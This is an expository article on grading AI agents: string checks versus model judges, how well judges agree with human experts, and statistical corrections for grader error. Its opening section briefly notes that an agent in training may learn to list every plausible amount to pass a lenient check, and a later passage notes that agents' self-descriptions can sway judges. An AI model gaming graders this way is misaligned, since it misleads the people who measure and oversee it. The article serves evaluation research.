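Suppose the reference answer to the question about the remaining flights is correctly set to 708. One agent replies "$708, not $1,628" and another replies "$1,628, not $708". A check that only looks for 708 accepts both, and a stricter one that fails any reply with a second amount rejects both. No rule based only on which amounts appear can distinguish them.

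The better choice depends on how often agents give each kind of reply. Say that 60 of an agent's 1,000 replies contain the right amount along with another one, and that 45 of these are right and 15 wrong. The lenient check makes 15 false acceptances, and the strict check makes 45 false rejections. More generally, let w be the share of such replies that are wrong, and suppose that a false acceptance does k times as much harm as a false rejection. The strict check is better when

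k × w > 1 − w, or w > 1 / (k + 1).

In this example w is 1/4, so the strict check is better only if a false acceptance is more than three times as harmful as a false rejection. It might well be in training, where w may also rise as the agent learns to mention every plausible amount.

Vaghasiya and colleagues' own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, grades strictly. It checks facts such as whether the agent created a file or updated a record, and an attempt fails if any required check does. A model judge assesses qualities such as communication, but it can't overrule a failed check. Experts disagreed with 19 of 420 verdicts. All 19 were false rejections, about 5% of the 365 attempts the experts considered successful. The grader passed none of the 55 attempts they considered failures, although a sample this small can't rule out a false acceptance rate of up to 5%.

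Six of the false rejections affected GPT-4o-mini and none affected Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to the grader, Sonnet completed eight more of the 70 tasks than GPT-4o-mini, but according to the experts, only two more. A strict check can therefore exaggerate the gap between two agents even if it never passes a wrong answer.

If the agent has to put the amount in a separate field, as in WebArena Verified, a program can reduce both errors by comparing that field strictly and ignoring the explanation. The agent then has to fill in the field correctly.

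### Right answers in the wrong format

An agent that finds the right amount but writes it in the wrong format has done the research but failed to follow instructions. Researchers disagree about whether rejecting its answer counts as a false rejection, and the choice affects every error rate above.

Zhu and colleagues count a wrongly formatted answer as a true failure if the task stated the format. By this standard, the agent is at fault when GAIA's program rejects "90 participants". GAIA passed both of the checklist's tests for answer matching, because its prompt states the format and its answers are hard to guess. *VADE* (2026), which tests agents on questions from professional sources, takes a similar position. Its developers had Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra review tasks for flaws. Ten times, a model objected to equivalent wording or to an ordinary requirement on precision or format,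 and the developers counted these objections as false alarms.

Wu and colleagues preferred not to let formatting affect ExCyTIn-Bench's scores. Gan and colleagues' reviewers did much the same when they accepted right answers in incompatible formats. Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, some of the 47 successes the reviewers recovered would count as failures again.

Even lenient reviewers can't excuse every format error. A person can understand an answer in the wrong format, but a browser can't carry out a malformed command to click a button. In the setting with a guide and 25 actions, Gan and colleagues attributed nine of the 102 remaining failures to invalid action formats of this kind.

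The rule about stated formats doesn't help when the instructions are unclear. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) reports a task where an agent had to fill a database column described only as the growth rate of each country's gross national product. The agent gave growth of 4.41% as 0.0441, while the reference was 4.41. An exact string comparison rejected the values for all 178 countries that had one, though every value matched when multiplied by 100. Adding "as a percentage" to the description would have helped, but a small numerical tolerance would not, because the values differed by a factor of 100.

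When a question makes the required format clear, whether format should affect the grade depends on who will use the answer. A program that reads an agent's output may crash on "90 participants", while a person would hardly notice the extra word. A benchmark can serve both kinds of user by reporting one score for correct content and another for correct content in the required format. Suppose agent A scores 80% on the first and 60% on the second, while agent B scores 70% on both. A strict string check ranks B first, and a judge that ignores format ranks A first. A developer who sees both scores might choose A and add a step that reformats its answers.

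Scoring content separately from format can take little extra work. If a judge reviews only the replies that a strict program rejected, the program's passes give the score for content and format together, and adding the judge's passes gives the score for content alone.

Benchmark builders can also look for format problems before release. For *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a test of how agents cope with unreliable tools, reviewers compared exact-match results with human judgments on a random sample of 100 tasks. If a reference answer was too brittle or allowed several valid forms, they revised its format and checked the task again. If 3% of a benchmark's tasks have such a problem, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

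## How far judges agree with people and with one another

Model judges avoid many of the false rejections that string checks make, but they also make mistakes. Researchers find out how many by comparing the judges' verdicts with people's.

In the largest of these tests for agents, the judge assesses a whole run, from the request to the agent's last action. This is harder than comparing one answer with a reference, because the judge has to work out what the agent did from a log, and perhaps some screenshots, and then decide whether that fulfils the request. The error rates below therefore don't apply to reference matching, where Chandak and colleagues found that good models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

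### Expert labels on web-agent runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 runs by agents built on four models. The 351 tasks came from five existing benchmarks, including WebArena, and ranged from online shopping to updating schedules in workplace software. Six experts who research web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning and marked whether each run had succeeded. A second expert also labelled one agent's WebArena runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

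Lù and colleagues then compared 12 model judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based graders with the experts' labels on 1,106 of the runs. Precision is the share of a grader's accepted runs that the experts also labeled successful. Recall is the share of the runs the experts labeled successful that the grader also accepts, so the false rejection rate is 100% minus recall.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
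|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge design | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No model judge reached 70% precision. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 runs really succeed. At these rates, the rules would accept about 200 runs, 32 of them wrongly, for a reported success rate of 20%. GPT-4o would accept about 357, 108 of them wrongly, for a reported rate of 36%. GPT-4o's figure is closer to the true 30% partly because the roughly 51 successes it misses offset some of the 108 failures it wrongly accepts.

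The rules rejected 44% of the successful runs, about twice the share that Gan and colleagues found on WebArena-Lite with GPT-5.5. The difference may come from the older agents or the mix of benchmarks. In one case, a rule rejected the right answer, Acadia National Park, because the agent gave it in a full sentence.

The judges tended to overlook details of the request. An agent told to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box found the right one but only put it in the cart, and the judge counted this as a purchase. Another agent got the driving time the user had asked for on the screen but then reported the task as impossible, and the judge passed it because the time was visible. How an agent describes its work can also sway a judge.

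These errors changed the order of the agents. Here are their success rates on the WebArena tasks:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

GPT-4o scored nine points higher than Qwen2.5-VL when experts graded the runs, but lower under both the judge and the rules. The judge overstated Qwen's success rate by 19 points and GPT-4o's by 8, so subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't correct the ranking. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), which reanalysed 15 graders' verdicts on the 1,106 runs, also found that a judge's error depends on which version of an agent it grades. A developer who has checked a judge against people on one version of an agent can't assume it is equally accurate on the next.

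### Newer judges on the same runs

Current models no longer show the low precision found in 2025. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, ran newer judges on 292 of the runs, 32% of which the experts had labelled successful. Each judge estimated the probability that a run had succeeded, and an estimate of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance. The last column below is calculated from the other two and the 32% success rate.

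| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 19% |

These judges erred in the opposite direction. They accepted only 2 to 9% of the failed runs but rejected 35 to 65% of the successful ones, much as the benchmarks' rules did in 2025.

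Opus missed nearly half of the successful runs partly because the cutoff was 0.5. Subramanian also measured how often a judge gives a randomly chosen successful run a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed one. Opus did so 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it can tell the two kinds of run apart quite well. If a judge gives most successful runs a probability of 0.4 and most failed runs 0.1, a cutoff of 0.5 rejects nearly everything, but a cutoff of 0.25 works well. A developer can choose the cutoff by trying several on runs that people have labelled. Lowering it will usually let in more failed runs too.

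The judges also saw no screenshots, only the first 400 characters of the agent's reasoning at each step and a shortened text version of the final page. Almost a third of the runs came from a benchmark whose tasks depend on images. But the GPT-4o judge in the first table had no screenshots either, and it was far more lenient, so missing images can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the experts' labels may also be wrong. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 of the highest-quality runs that the original experts had labelled successful and disagreed with eight. One task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent opened a mattress advertisement with a screenshot from a phone. If the same share of all the success labels were wrong, a perfect judge would appear to have a recall of 73%. This estimate is rough,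 because one person did the rechecking and, with a sample of 30, the true share could be anywhere from 12 to 46%. The recheck still suggests that some of the labelled successes that the newer judges rejected were failures.

### Judges of phone agents

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, did a similar study of agents that operate Android phones. They collected 931 runs by four agents in 68 apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each run, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time on average. They settled disagreements by discussion. About 53% of the runs succeeded, so 88.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.77.

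The researchers tried six ways of presenting a run to a judge, each with five models. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best result came from the simplest method, which gives the model a list of the agent's actions and 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. More elaborate methods, such as first breaking the task into intermediate goals, did not reliably help.

The best judge's 90.9% is its agreement with labels that people settled after discussion, whereas the 88.4% is the agreement between two students, either of whom could have made a mistake. If each student matched the settled label with probability a, and their mistakes were independent, two students would agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Setting this to 0.884 gives an a of about 0.94. By that estimate, a typical student was somewhat more accurate than the best judge, even though the students' agreement with each other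 was lower than the judge's agreement with the settled labels.

Two judges with similar accuracy can also make opposite mistakes. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at runs that a model misjudged under at least four of the five methods taken from earlier benchmarks. GPT-5-mini had 48 such runs, of which 30 were false rejections. It often relied too heavily on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. Qwen2.5-VL had 78, of which 71 were false acceptances. It tended to accept half-finished work or ignore a condition, such as a requirement to find the nearest car park. Only 22 runs were on both lists, so most of these errors were specific to one model rather than caused by runs that were hard for both.

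The choice of judge moved some agents by up to 13 places in the rankings. Judges that did well on both precision and recall ranked agents more faithfully, while precision alone had no relation to the quality of the ranking. This makes sense because a judge can reach high precision by accepting only the most obvious successes, and some agents may produce more of those than others.

Precision may matter more in training. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained agents using rewards from several judges, two of which were equally accurate (88.8%) but had precisions of 93.7% and 80.2%. The agent trained with the more precise judge succeeded on 42.6% of easier tasks, compared with 39.9% for the other. This is weak evidence, because the gap disappeared on the full set of tasks when the researchers compared the final versions of the agents instead of the best ones. Training with a rule-based checker, which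 was 94.6% accurate, worked better than training with either judge, giving a success rate of 54.6%.

Agreement is higher when the criteria for success are explicit. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests whether phone agents complete tasks in the way a particular user prefers, and its judge grades them against explicit criteria. On 100 runs, the judge agreed with human annotators on whether the task succeeded 97.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.94. The criteria probably help because they specify which parts of the request matter. Only one person labelled each run, though, so the study doesn't measure how well people agree with one another.

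### Eleven judges and 104 finished runs

A developer without human labels may simply pick a capable model as the judge. In *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, Zunic describes how much that choice can matter. Zunic co-founded Browser Use, a company that sells web agents, and the post promotes its product, but the result is unflattering to the company's own benchmark.

Browser Use had 11 judges give a pass or a fail to each of 104 finished runs by an agent built on GPT-5.5. The judges unanimously passed 48 runs and unanimously failed nine, but disagreed about the other 47 (45%). The agent scored 62.5% with the strictest judge and 83.7% with the most lenient, a difference of 22 runs.

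Some of the disagreement was over what the task allowed. In one task, the agent had to open one of a website's recommended "spaces" and report how many followers a top contributor had. The page of recommendations required a login, so the agent used a different, public space and correctly reported 227 followers. Five judges passed it and six failed it, all working from the same screenshots and answer, because they disagreed about whether a substitute was acceptable. Stating in the task whether substitutes count would settle this, but using a more capable judge would not.

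Zunic recommends asking the judge for a score from 0 to 100 instead of a pass or fail. If a judge gives the same run 49 one time and 51 the next, the average score barely changes, but with a pass mark of 50 the run goes from a fail to a pass. When Browser Use ran one judge four times with a small change in its settings, the pass rate varied by 20 points and the average score by half a point.

The company also runs the judge three times and takes the middle score. This removes stray errors, but it can also remove the correct score. Suppose an agent searching for listings under $2,000 sets the filter to $20,000 at step 34 of a long run. The judge misses the mistake twice, giving scores of 96 and 98, and catches it once, giving 10. The middle score is 96. Zunic accepts this drawback and says the method makes a judge consistent but not necessarily correct. People had labelled all 104 runs, but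 the post doesn't report how often each judge matched their labels, so readers can't tell which of the eleven judges to prefer.

### How the judge's definition of success changes a comparison

The instructions to a judge can matter as much as the model. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) had three models judge the AgentRewardBench runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL on 300 shared tasks, using the same runs and evidence under two rules. Under the first rule, the judge decided whether the agent had probably succeeded. Under the second, it counted a run as a success only if the record supported that conclusion.

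| Judge | Rule | Qwen | Claude | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Probably succeeded | 18.3% | 26.7% | 8.3 points |
| Astra | Record supports success | 13.2% | 14.5% | 1.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Probably succeeded | 25.2% | 31.2% | 6.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Record supports success | 17.0% | 21.8% | 4.8 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | Probably succeeded | 23.0% | 32.5% | 9.5 points |
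| Kimi K2.5 | Record supports success | 17.2% | 24.7% | 7.5 points |

With Astra as the judge, the stricter rule removed most of Claude's lead. The lead also shrank with the other two judges, but so little that chance could explain it. Claude stayed ahead in every row, so the change doesn't show in the ranking.

A third version of the instructions, which let Astra mark a run as unresolved, helps to explain the drop. Astra found proof of success about equally often for both agents, in 14.3% of Claude's runs and 13.0% of Qwen's. It found proof of failure in 62.5% of Claude's runs and 74.3% of Qwen's, and marked the remaining 23.2% and 12.7% as unresolved. Claude's lead under the more generous rule thus came largely from runs whose records proved neither success nor failure.

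Sometimes the missing evidence was a single link between two facts. One task was to order a "Development Laptop (PC)", and Qwen's confirmation page named a Dell XPS 13. When asked what had probably happened, Astra concluded that Qwen had bought the wrong machine and accepted only Claude's run. The product page showed that both names referred to the same laptop. When the researchers added this information, Astra accepted both runs and Claude's advantage on the task disappeared. Extra evidence can also create an advantage. In another task, information about where products were on the page showed that Qwen had clicked the wrong one, which gave Claude an advantage.

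Human and rule-based grading differ even more on these runs. Claude leads Qwen by 10.67 points (32 of the 300 tasks) according to the experts' labels, but by only 0.67 points (two tasks) according to the benchmarks' own graders. Wang, Xue and colleagues argue that anyone who claims an improvement should first say which kind of success they mean. Human labels on a sample of the tasks can then help correct the judge's estimate of the difference.

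### When models agree with each other but not with people

Agreement among several judges makes a verdict more trustworthy if their errors are unrelated, but models learn from similar data and may make the same mistakes. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, using answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models scored each of 1,182 answers on three criteria. Task quality covers requirements that a judge can verify. The researchers class the other two, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (made-up content), as subjective.

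Each agreement figure is a correlation averaged over pairs of raters. The correlation is 1 if two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if the scores are unrelated.

| Criterion | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

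On task quality, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among people. On the other two criteria, it was 58% and 66% as high, even though the models agreed with one another about as well as people did. The middle column alone does not show how differently models and people scored acceptability.

This supports a divide between questions that a judge can check and questions that it can't, but the divide isn't sharp. People agreed little better on whether an answer contains made-up content than they did on language, even though the first seems like a factual question. Only one criterion represents the checkable side, and people agreed only modestly on that one too. The gap also varied by language, from large in Bengali to almost absent in Telugu.

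As with the phone agents, a judge's measured agreement depends on what it is compared with. The models' correlation on task quality rises from 0.418 to 0.519 when they are compared with the average of all three people. That is higher than the 0.474 between two people, but an average is easier to match because individual quirks partly cancel out. A fair comparison would score a model and a person against the same people.

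Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether a panel of models would do better than a single model. They held out one person, then compared that person and the models with the average of the other two people. On task quality, the average of two models matched the held-out person. On linguistic acceptability, the average of five models had a correlation of about 0.38, compared with 0.43 for the person. On hallucinations, the figures were about 0.41 and 0.44. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that a panel of any size would still fall short of the person on both, though the gap on hallucinations is tiny and the estimate extends a trend from only five models. Panels do help, because averaging reduces the models' individual errors, but it doesn't remove the errors they share.

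The gap was wider for health advice. In a second set, models and people compared 2,430 pairs of answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam and chose the better one. Kappa was 0.445 between models and 0.128 between models and people. The labels in this set don't identify individual raters, so agreement between people can't be calculated.

A few examples suggest what the models missed. Everyone agreed about answers on the difference between a debit card and a credit card, but not about answers to someone who asked how to complain about a local health centre that demanded money for treatment. The models favoured detailed instructions for filing a complaint. People also cared whether the answer recognised that the patient might fear retaliation and still depend on the centre, and whether it suggested someone who could help. In another case, a parent asked which department should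 stitch a child's cut forehead without leaving a large scar. The models favoured a plastic surgeon, while people gave weight to cheaper, easier-to-reach care. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Explicit criteria could close some of this gap. HealthBench's grader agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, but physicians have already decided what each answer should contain. The judges in this study were given only broad headings, such as helpfulness, with no definition of a helpful answer. Showing one model some answers that people had already scored also helped. Its correlation with people on health advice was 0.18, compared with an average of 0.08 for untrained models. Ordinary training on people's scores made the models use more of the scale and changed how they scored individual answers, but moved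 those scores very little towards people's judgments.

### An automatic grader and non-experts

Few developers can afford to have experts grade every answer, so the realistic alternative to a model is often a person with no special training. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation RAND, compared the two. GPT-4.1 and small groups of non-experts graded the same work with the same rubric, and the researchers measured how far each grade was from the experts' grade, as a percentage of the grading scale.

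After some training, three administrative assistants graded 47 school essays on a scale from 1 to 6. Their average error was about 16%, and GPT-4.1's was 3 percentage points lower, a statistically significant but small difference of roughly a sixth of a grade. Three research assistants who had taken at most introductory college biology graded answers to 48 specialised biology questions. Their average error was 19%, compared with 13% for GPT-4.1. When Dev and colleagues adjusted for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

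The experts graded the essays with a standard rubric that describes each grade, and the assistants and GPT-4.1 received the same description. This may explain why the model did well even though grading essays involves taste. Each group had only three people, so the study is weak evidence about non-experts in general. It also isn't evidence that GPT-4.1 could replace the experts, because the assistants and the model were both measured against the experts' grades.

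GPT-4.1 took less than a thousandth of the time the assistants did and cost less than a thousandth as much. Even at the rates of a typical crowdworking site, people would have cost over 400 times as much as the model. So the model looks like a better choice than a few untrained graders, provided somebody has written a good rubric and checked the results against experts.

Giving the model the whole rubric in one request, the simplest method, usually worked best. On a test of whether chatbots comply with harmful requests, having a model split the rubric into smaller weighted criteria raised GPT-4.1's error from 10% to 24%. On the biology questions, which came with lists of required points written by experts, some weaker models did better when they marked one point at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26%, worse than the non-experts', to 16%, slightly better than theirs. GPT-4.1's error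 rose slightly, from 12% to 14%.

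## How grader errors change a score, and how to correct it

A benchmark usually publishes one figure for each agent, the share of its answers that the grader accepted. Let p be the share of the agent's answers that are really right, s the share of right answers the grader accepts, and c the share of wrong answers it rejects. The grader then accepts a share s of the right answers and a share 1 − c of the wrong ones, so the published score q is

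q = s p + (1 − c)(1 − p).

Suppose a strict string check accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 99% of wrong ones, while a lenient judge accepts 97% and rejects 90%. The string check's false rejections would then be about as common as those that Gan and colleagues found on WebArena-Lite. The two graders would give these scores:

| True success rate | Strict string check | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
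| 10% | 8.9% | 18.7% |
| 50% | 40.5% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 72.1% | 88.3% |

Switching from the string check to the judge raises the middle agent's score by 13 points, although its answers haven't changed.

False acceptances matter most for weak agents, because most of their answers are wrong. Out of 100 answers from the weakest agent, the judge wrongly accepts 9, which make up nearly half of the agent's score. Out of 100 from the strongest agent, the judge wrongly accepts only one. False rejections matter most for strong agents. The string check wrongly rejects 18 of every 100 answers from the strongest agent but only 2 from the weakest.

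Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two errors cancel when an agent's true success rate is (1 − c) / [(1 − c) + (1 − s)]. For the lenient judge, this rate is 77%. The judge overstates the scores of agents below 77% and understates the scores of agents above it.

### When grader errors change the ranking

If s and c are the same for every agent, the measured gap between any two agents is the true gap multiplied by s + c − 1. The string check would shrink a 10-point lead to 7.9 points, and the judge would shrink it to 8.7. The agents' order stays the same, apart from chance.

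A grader can change the order of agents when it treats them differently, as an incomplete whitelist does. A string check can also do this when agents word their answers differently. Suppose a terse agent is right 50% of the time and a wordier one 55%. The check never accepts a wrong answer (c = 1), but it accepts 95% of the terse agent's right answers and only 80% of the wordier agent's. The terse agent then scores 47.5% and the wordier one 44%. The wordier agent would score higher only if the check accepted more than about 86% of its right answers.

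*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a larger reversal with real judges. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the judge it appeared to be 12.7 points less accurate. The judge's s + c − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. A value of 0 would mean that the verdicts were unrelated to whether the answers were right. A second judge also wrongly scored Gemma below Qwen, by 11.5 points.

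A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank two agents in the wrong order. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that grades a share r of answers correctly can overstate one agent's score by 1 − r and understate another's by the same amount. If the judge is right on 96% of each agent's answers, each score could be off by 4 points, enough to reverse the order of two agents up to 8 points apart. This is the worst case, but the gap between leading agents is often much smaller than 8 points.

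### Working back to the true rate

A developer who knows s and c can solve the formula for p:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

For the lenient judge's score of 53.5%, the corrected score is (0.535 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.435 / 0.87, or 50%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The developer has to estimate s and c by having people label some answers that the judge has also graded. Those answers should resemble the ones in the benchmark. Suppose the lenient judge rejects 90% of the agent's real mistakes, but the developer tests it on wrong answers that are easy to spot and finds that it rejects 98% of them. The correction then gives 0.515 / 0.95, or 54.2%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected score.

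*MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, checked its judge on two spreadsheets for each of 109 criteria, one that met the criterion and one that deliberately violated it. The judge wrongly failed 0.3% of the good examples and missed 3.4% of the violations. It was also tested on real attempts by agents, because those are what it has to grade. Real mistakes may be harder to recognise than planted ones, or several may occur together.

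The estimates may also stop applying when the judge changes. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared judges on 120 labelled attempts at customer-service tasks. Whether a judge was too strict or too lenient depended on the model and on the information in its prompt. Adding the company's policy document had no effect on the weaker judge and made the stronger one stricter, but no better at telling good attempts from bad ones. A developer who changes the model or prompt should therefore run the new judge on the labelled answers, but can reuse the existing human labels.

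A new agent is a bigger problem because it may need new labels. To save labelling, Fiedler tried correcting both models' biology scores with one shared pair of error rates. With Mistral Large as the judge, this moved the estimated gap from −12.7 points to −33.0, but the true gap was +4.8. The correction divides by s + c − 1, so when that number is small, any mismatch between the shared error rates and a model's own has a large effect on its corrected score.

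### How the correction widens the interval

A corrected score is less certain than it looks, because s and c are themselves estimates. If the judge grades n answers, and people have separately labelled m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score as

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)².

The first term is the ordinary sampling error in the judge's score. The other two come from estimating c and s.

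Suppose the lenient judge accepts 535 of 1,000 answers. The usual 95% interval around the raw score is 53.5% ± 3.1 points, which excludes the true rate of 50%. If the developer knew s and c exactly, the corrected score would be 50% ± 3.6 points. With s and c estimated from 50 right and 50 wrong answers, it is 50% ± 6.5 points. Grading more answers with the judge would help only a little, since most of the uncertainty comes from having just 100 labeled answers to estimate s and c.

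A sample can also contain too few answers of one kind. The check of the judge for *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* included only 7 right answers. The judge accepted 6 of them, so the true value of s could be anywhere from about 42% to almost 100%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling a few right and a few wrong answers, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. For an agent with a true success rate of 10%, that is the wrong answers. If the lenient judge grades 1,000 of this agent's answers, labelling about 89 wrong and 11 right answers would give an interval of ±7.1 points, compared with ±9.1 for 50 of each. But having people label 100 random answers, without using a judge, would give ±5.9.

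The corrected score is not always more precise than the human labels alone, which is a real weakness of the method. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on human preferences between chatbot replies from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to improve precision. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

Correction can improve rankings or make them worse. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never ranked six chatbots in exactly the right order in 100 random splits of the data, while the corrected scores did in 37. GPT-4.1's raw scores gave the right order in 86 splits, but correcting them with labels for a tenth of the data reduced that to 46. With labels for 40% of the data, correction raised the number from 61 to 75. If a judge already ranks agents well, the noise added by a correction based on few labels may outweigh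 the bias it removes.

### Using a small human sample alongside the judge

The formula uses labels only to estimate s and c. Prediction-powered inference also uses how often people accepted the agent's answers. People label a random sample of the answers, the judge grades every answer, and the judge's verdicts help correct for an unusually easy or hard sample.

Suppose people accept 52 of 100 randomly chosen answers. The judge accepts 56 of the same 100, but only 53.5% of the agent's 1,000 other answers. The sample probably contains slightly too many right answers, so 52% is probably too high. The adjusted estimate is

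human rate in the sample + w × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate in the sample).

With w = 1, the estimate is 52 + (53.5 − 56), or 49.5%. With w = 0, the judge's verdicts have no effect and the estimate stays at 52%. Regressing the human labels on the judge's verdicts gives the best value of w, which is about 0.8 for this judge and makes the estimate 50%. If the judge is consistently too lenient, the leniency raises both of its rates and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

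To see how much this helps, compare the lenient judge with a real one from *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools on tasks with images. People passed 44 of 100 runs. The judge passed 32 of those 44 and 2 of the other 56, so it reported a success rate of 34%. If each judge also grades 1,000 further answers or runs, the three methods give these approximate 95% intervals:

| Method | Lenient judge | *MM-ToolSandBox* judge |
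|---|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | ±9.8 points | ±9.7 points |
| Correction using s and c | ±6.5 points | ±10.2 points |
| Human labels adjusted with the judge's verdicts | ±5.4 points | ±7.0 points |

For the real judge, correcting with s and c is slightly worse than ignoring the judge, while the adjusted estimate is clearly better.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference between the two corrections. It used Chatbot Arena comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with human labels for 10% of the data. Correcting with s and c gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which are almost useless. Regression-style adjustment gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide, and they contained the true value about as often as they should.

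Lee, Zeng and colleagues still prefer the first method because it works even when the share of right answers differs between the labelled answers and the new ones. Suppose the labels come from an old agent that is right 50% of the time, and the lenient judge overstated its score by 3.5 points. A new agent is right 90% of the time, and the judge reports 88.3%. Subtracting 3.5 points gives 84.8%, which is worse than no correction, but the first method's formula recovers 90%. The formula does so only if s and c are the same for both agents, and Fiedler's results show that this assumption is risky. Labelling a random sample of the new agent's answers is safer, and the adjusted estimate is then the better choice.

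The correction may not be enough if the judge is very poor. On the biology questions, Fiedler's adjusted estimates correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. Another approach is to measure the judge's errors separately for different kinds of answers, such as short and long ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimator that can do this.

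### Estimating a lead from 50 labelled pairs

A developer often wants to know how much better one agent is than another, and correcting each score separately can make that estimate worse. Wang, Xue and colleagues found an example when they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL, using the benchmarks' own verdicts as the truth. The judge understated Qwen's success rate by 6.50 points and Claude's by 5.83, so its estimate of Claude's lead was off by only 0.67 points. After correction with s and c, Qwen's rate was 1.52 points too low and Claude's was 5.37 points too high. Both scores were closer to the truth, but the error in the lead grew to 6.89 points.

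They recommend estimating the lead directly. For a random sample of tasks, people label both agents' runs, and each task gets a difference of 1 if only Claude succeeded, −1 if only Qwen did, and 0 otherwise. The judge's verdicts give the same kind of difference for all 300 tasks. A regression on the sampled tasks sets the weight w, as before, and the judge's verdicts adjust the lead found in the sample.

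Wang, Xue and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 of the 300 tasks, which would require labels for 100 runs. The adjustment reduced the mean squared error by 17 to 37% compared with using the 50 labelled pairs alone, depending on the judge and its instructions. Labelling another 8 to 22 pairs would have roughly the same benefit. With the adjustment, the 95% interval was narrow enough to tell which agent was ahead in 48 to 62% of the samples, up from 41% with the labelled pairs alone. Claude's true lead was more than 10 points according to the experts, so 50 pairs often weren't enough to confirm a fairly large difference, even with the adjustment.

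### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on such methods when the judge agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time but no more often than the agent succeeds. In that case, no estimator that is right on average can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge grades.

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts. With unlimited verdicts, each human label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues show that no unbiased method can do better. They also show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 under the condition above, so each label is worth at most two.

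When most answers are right, a judge can have a high agreement rate with people but a low correlation with their labels. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge accepts 85 of those and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. The judge agrees with people on 90 answers and reports exactly the right score, but it rejects only half of the wrong answers. Its ρ² is about 0.20, so combining 100 human labels with its verdicts gives an estimate at most as precise as one from 125 human labels alone.

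The same judge becomes less useful as agents improve. Adding the lenient judge's grades could make each label as informative as up to 4.2 labels alone when the agent is right half the time, but only about 2.1 when it is right 95% of the time.

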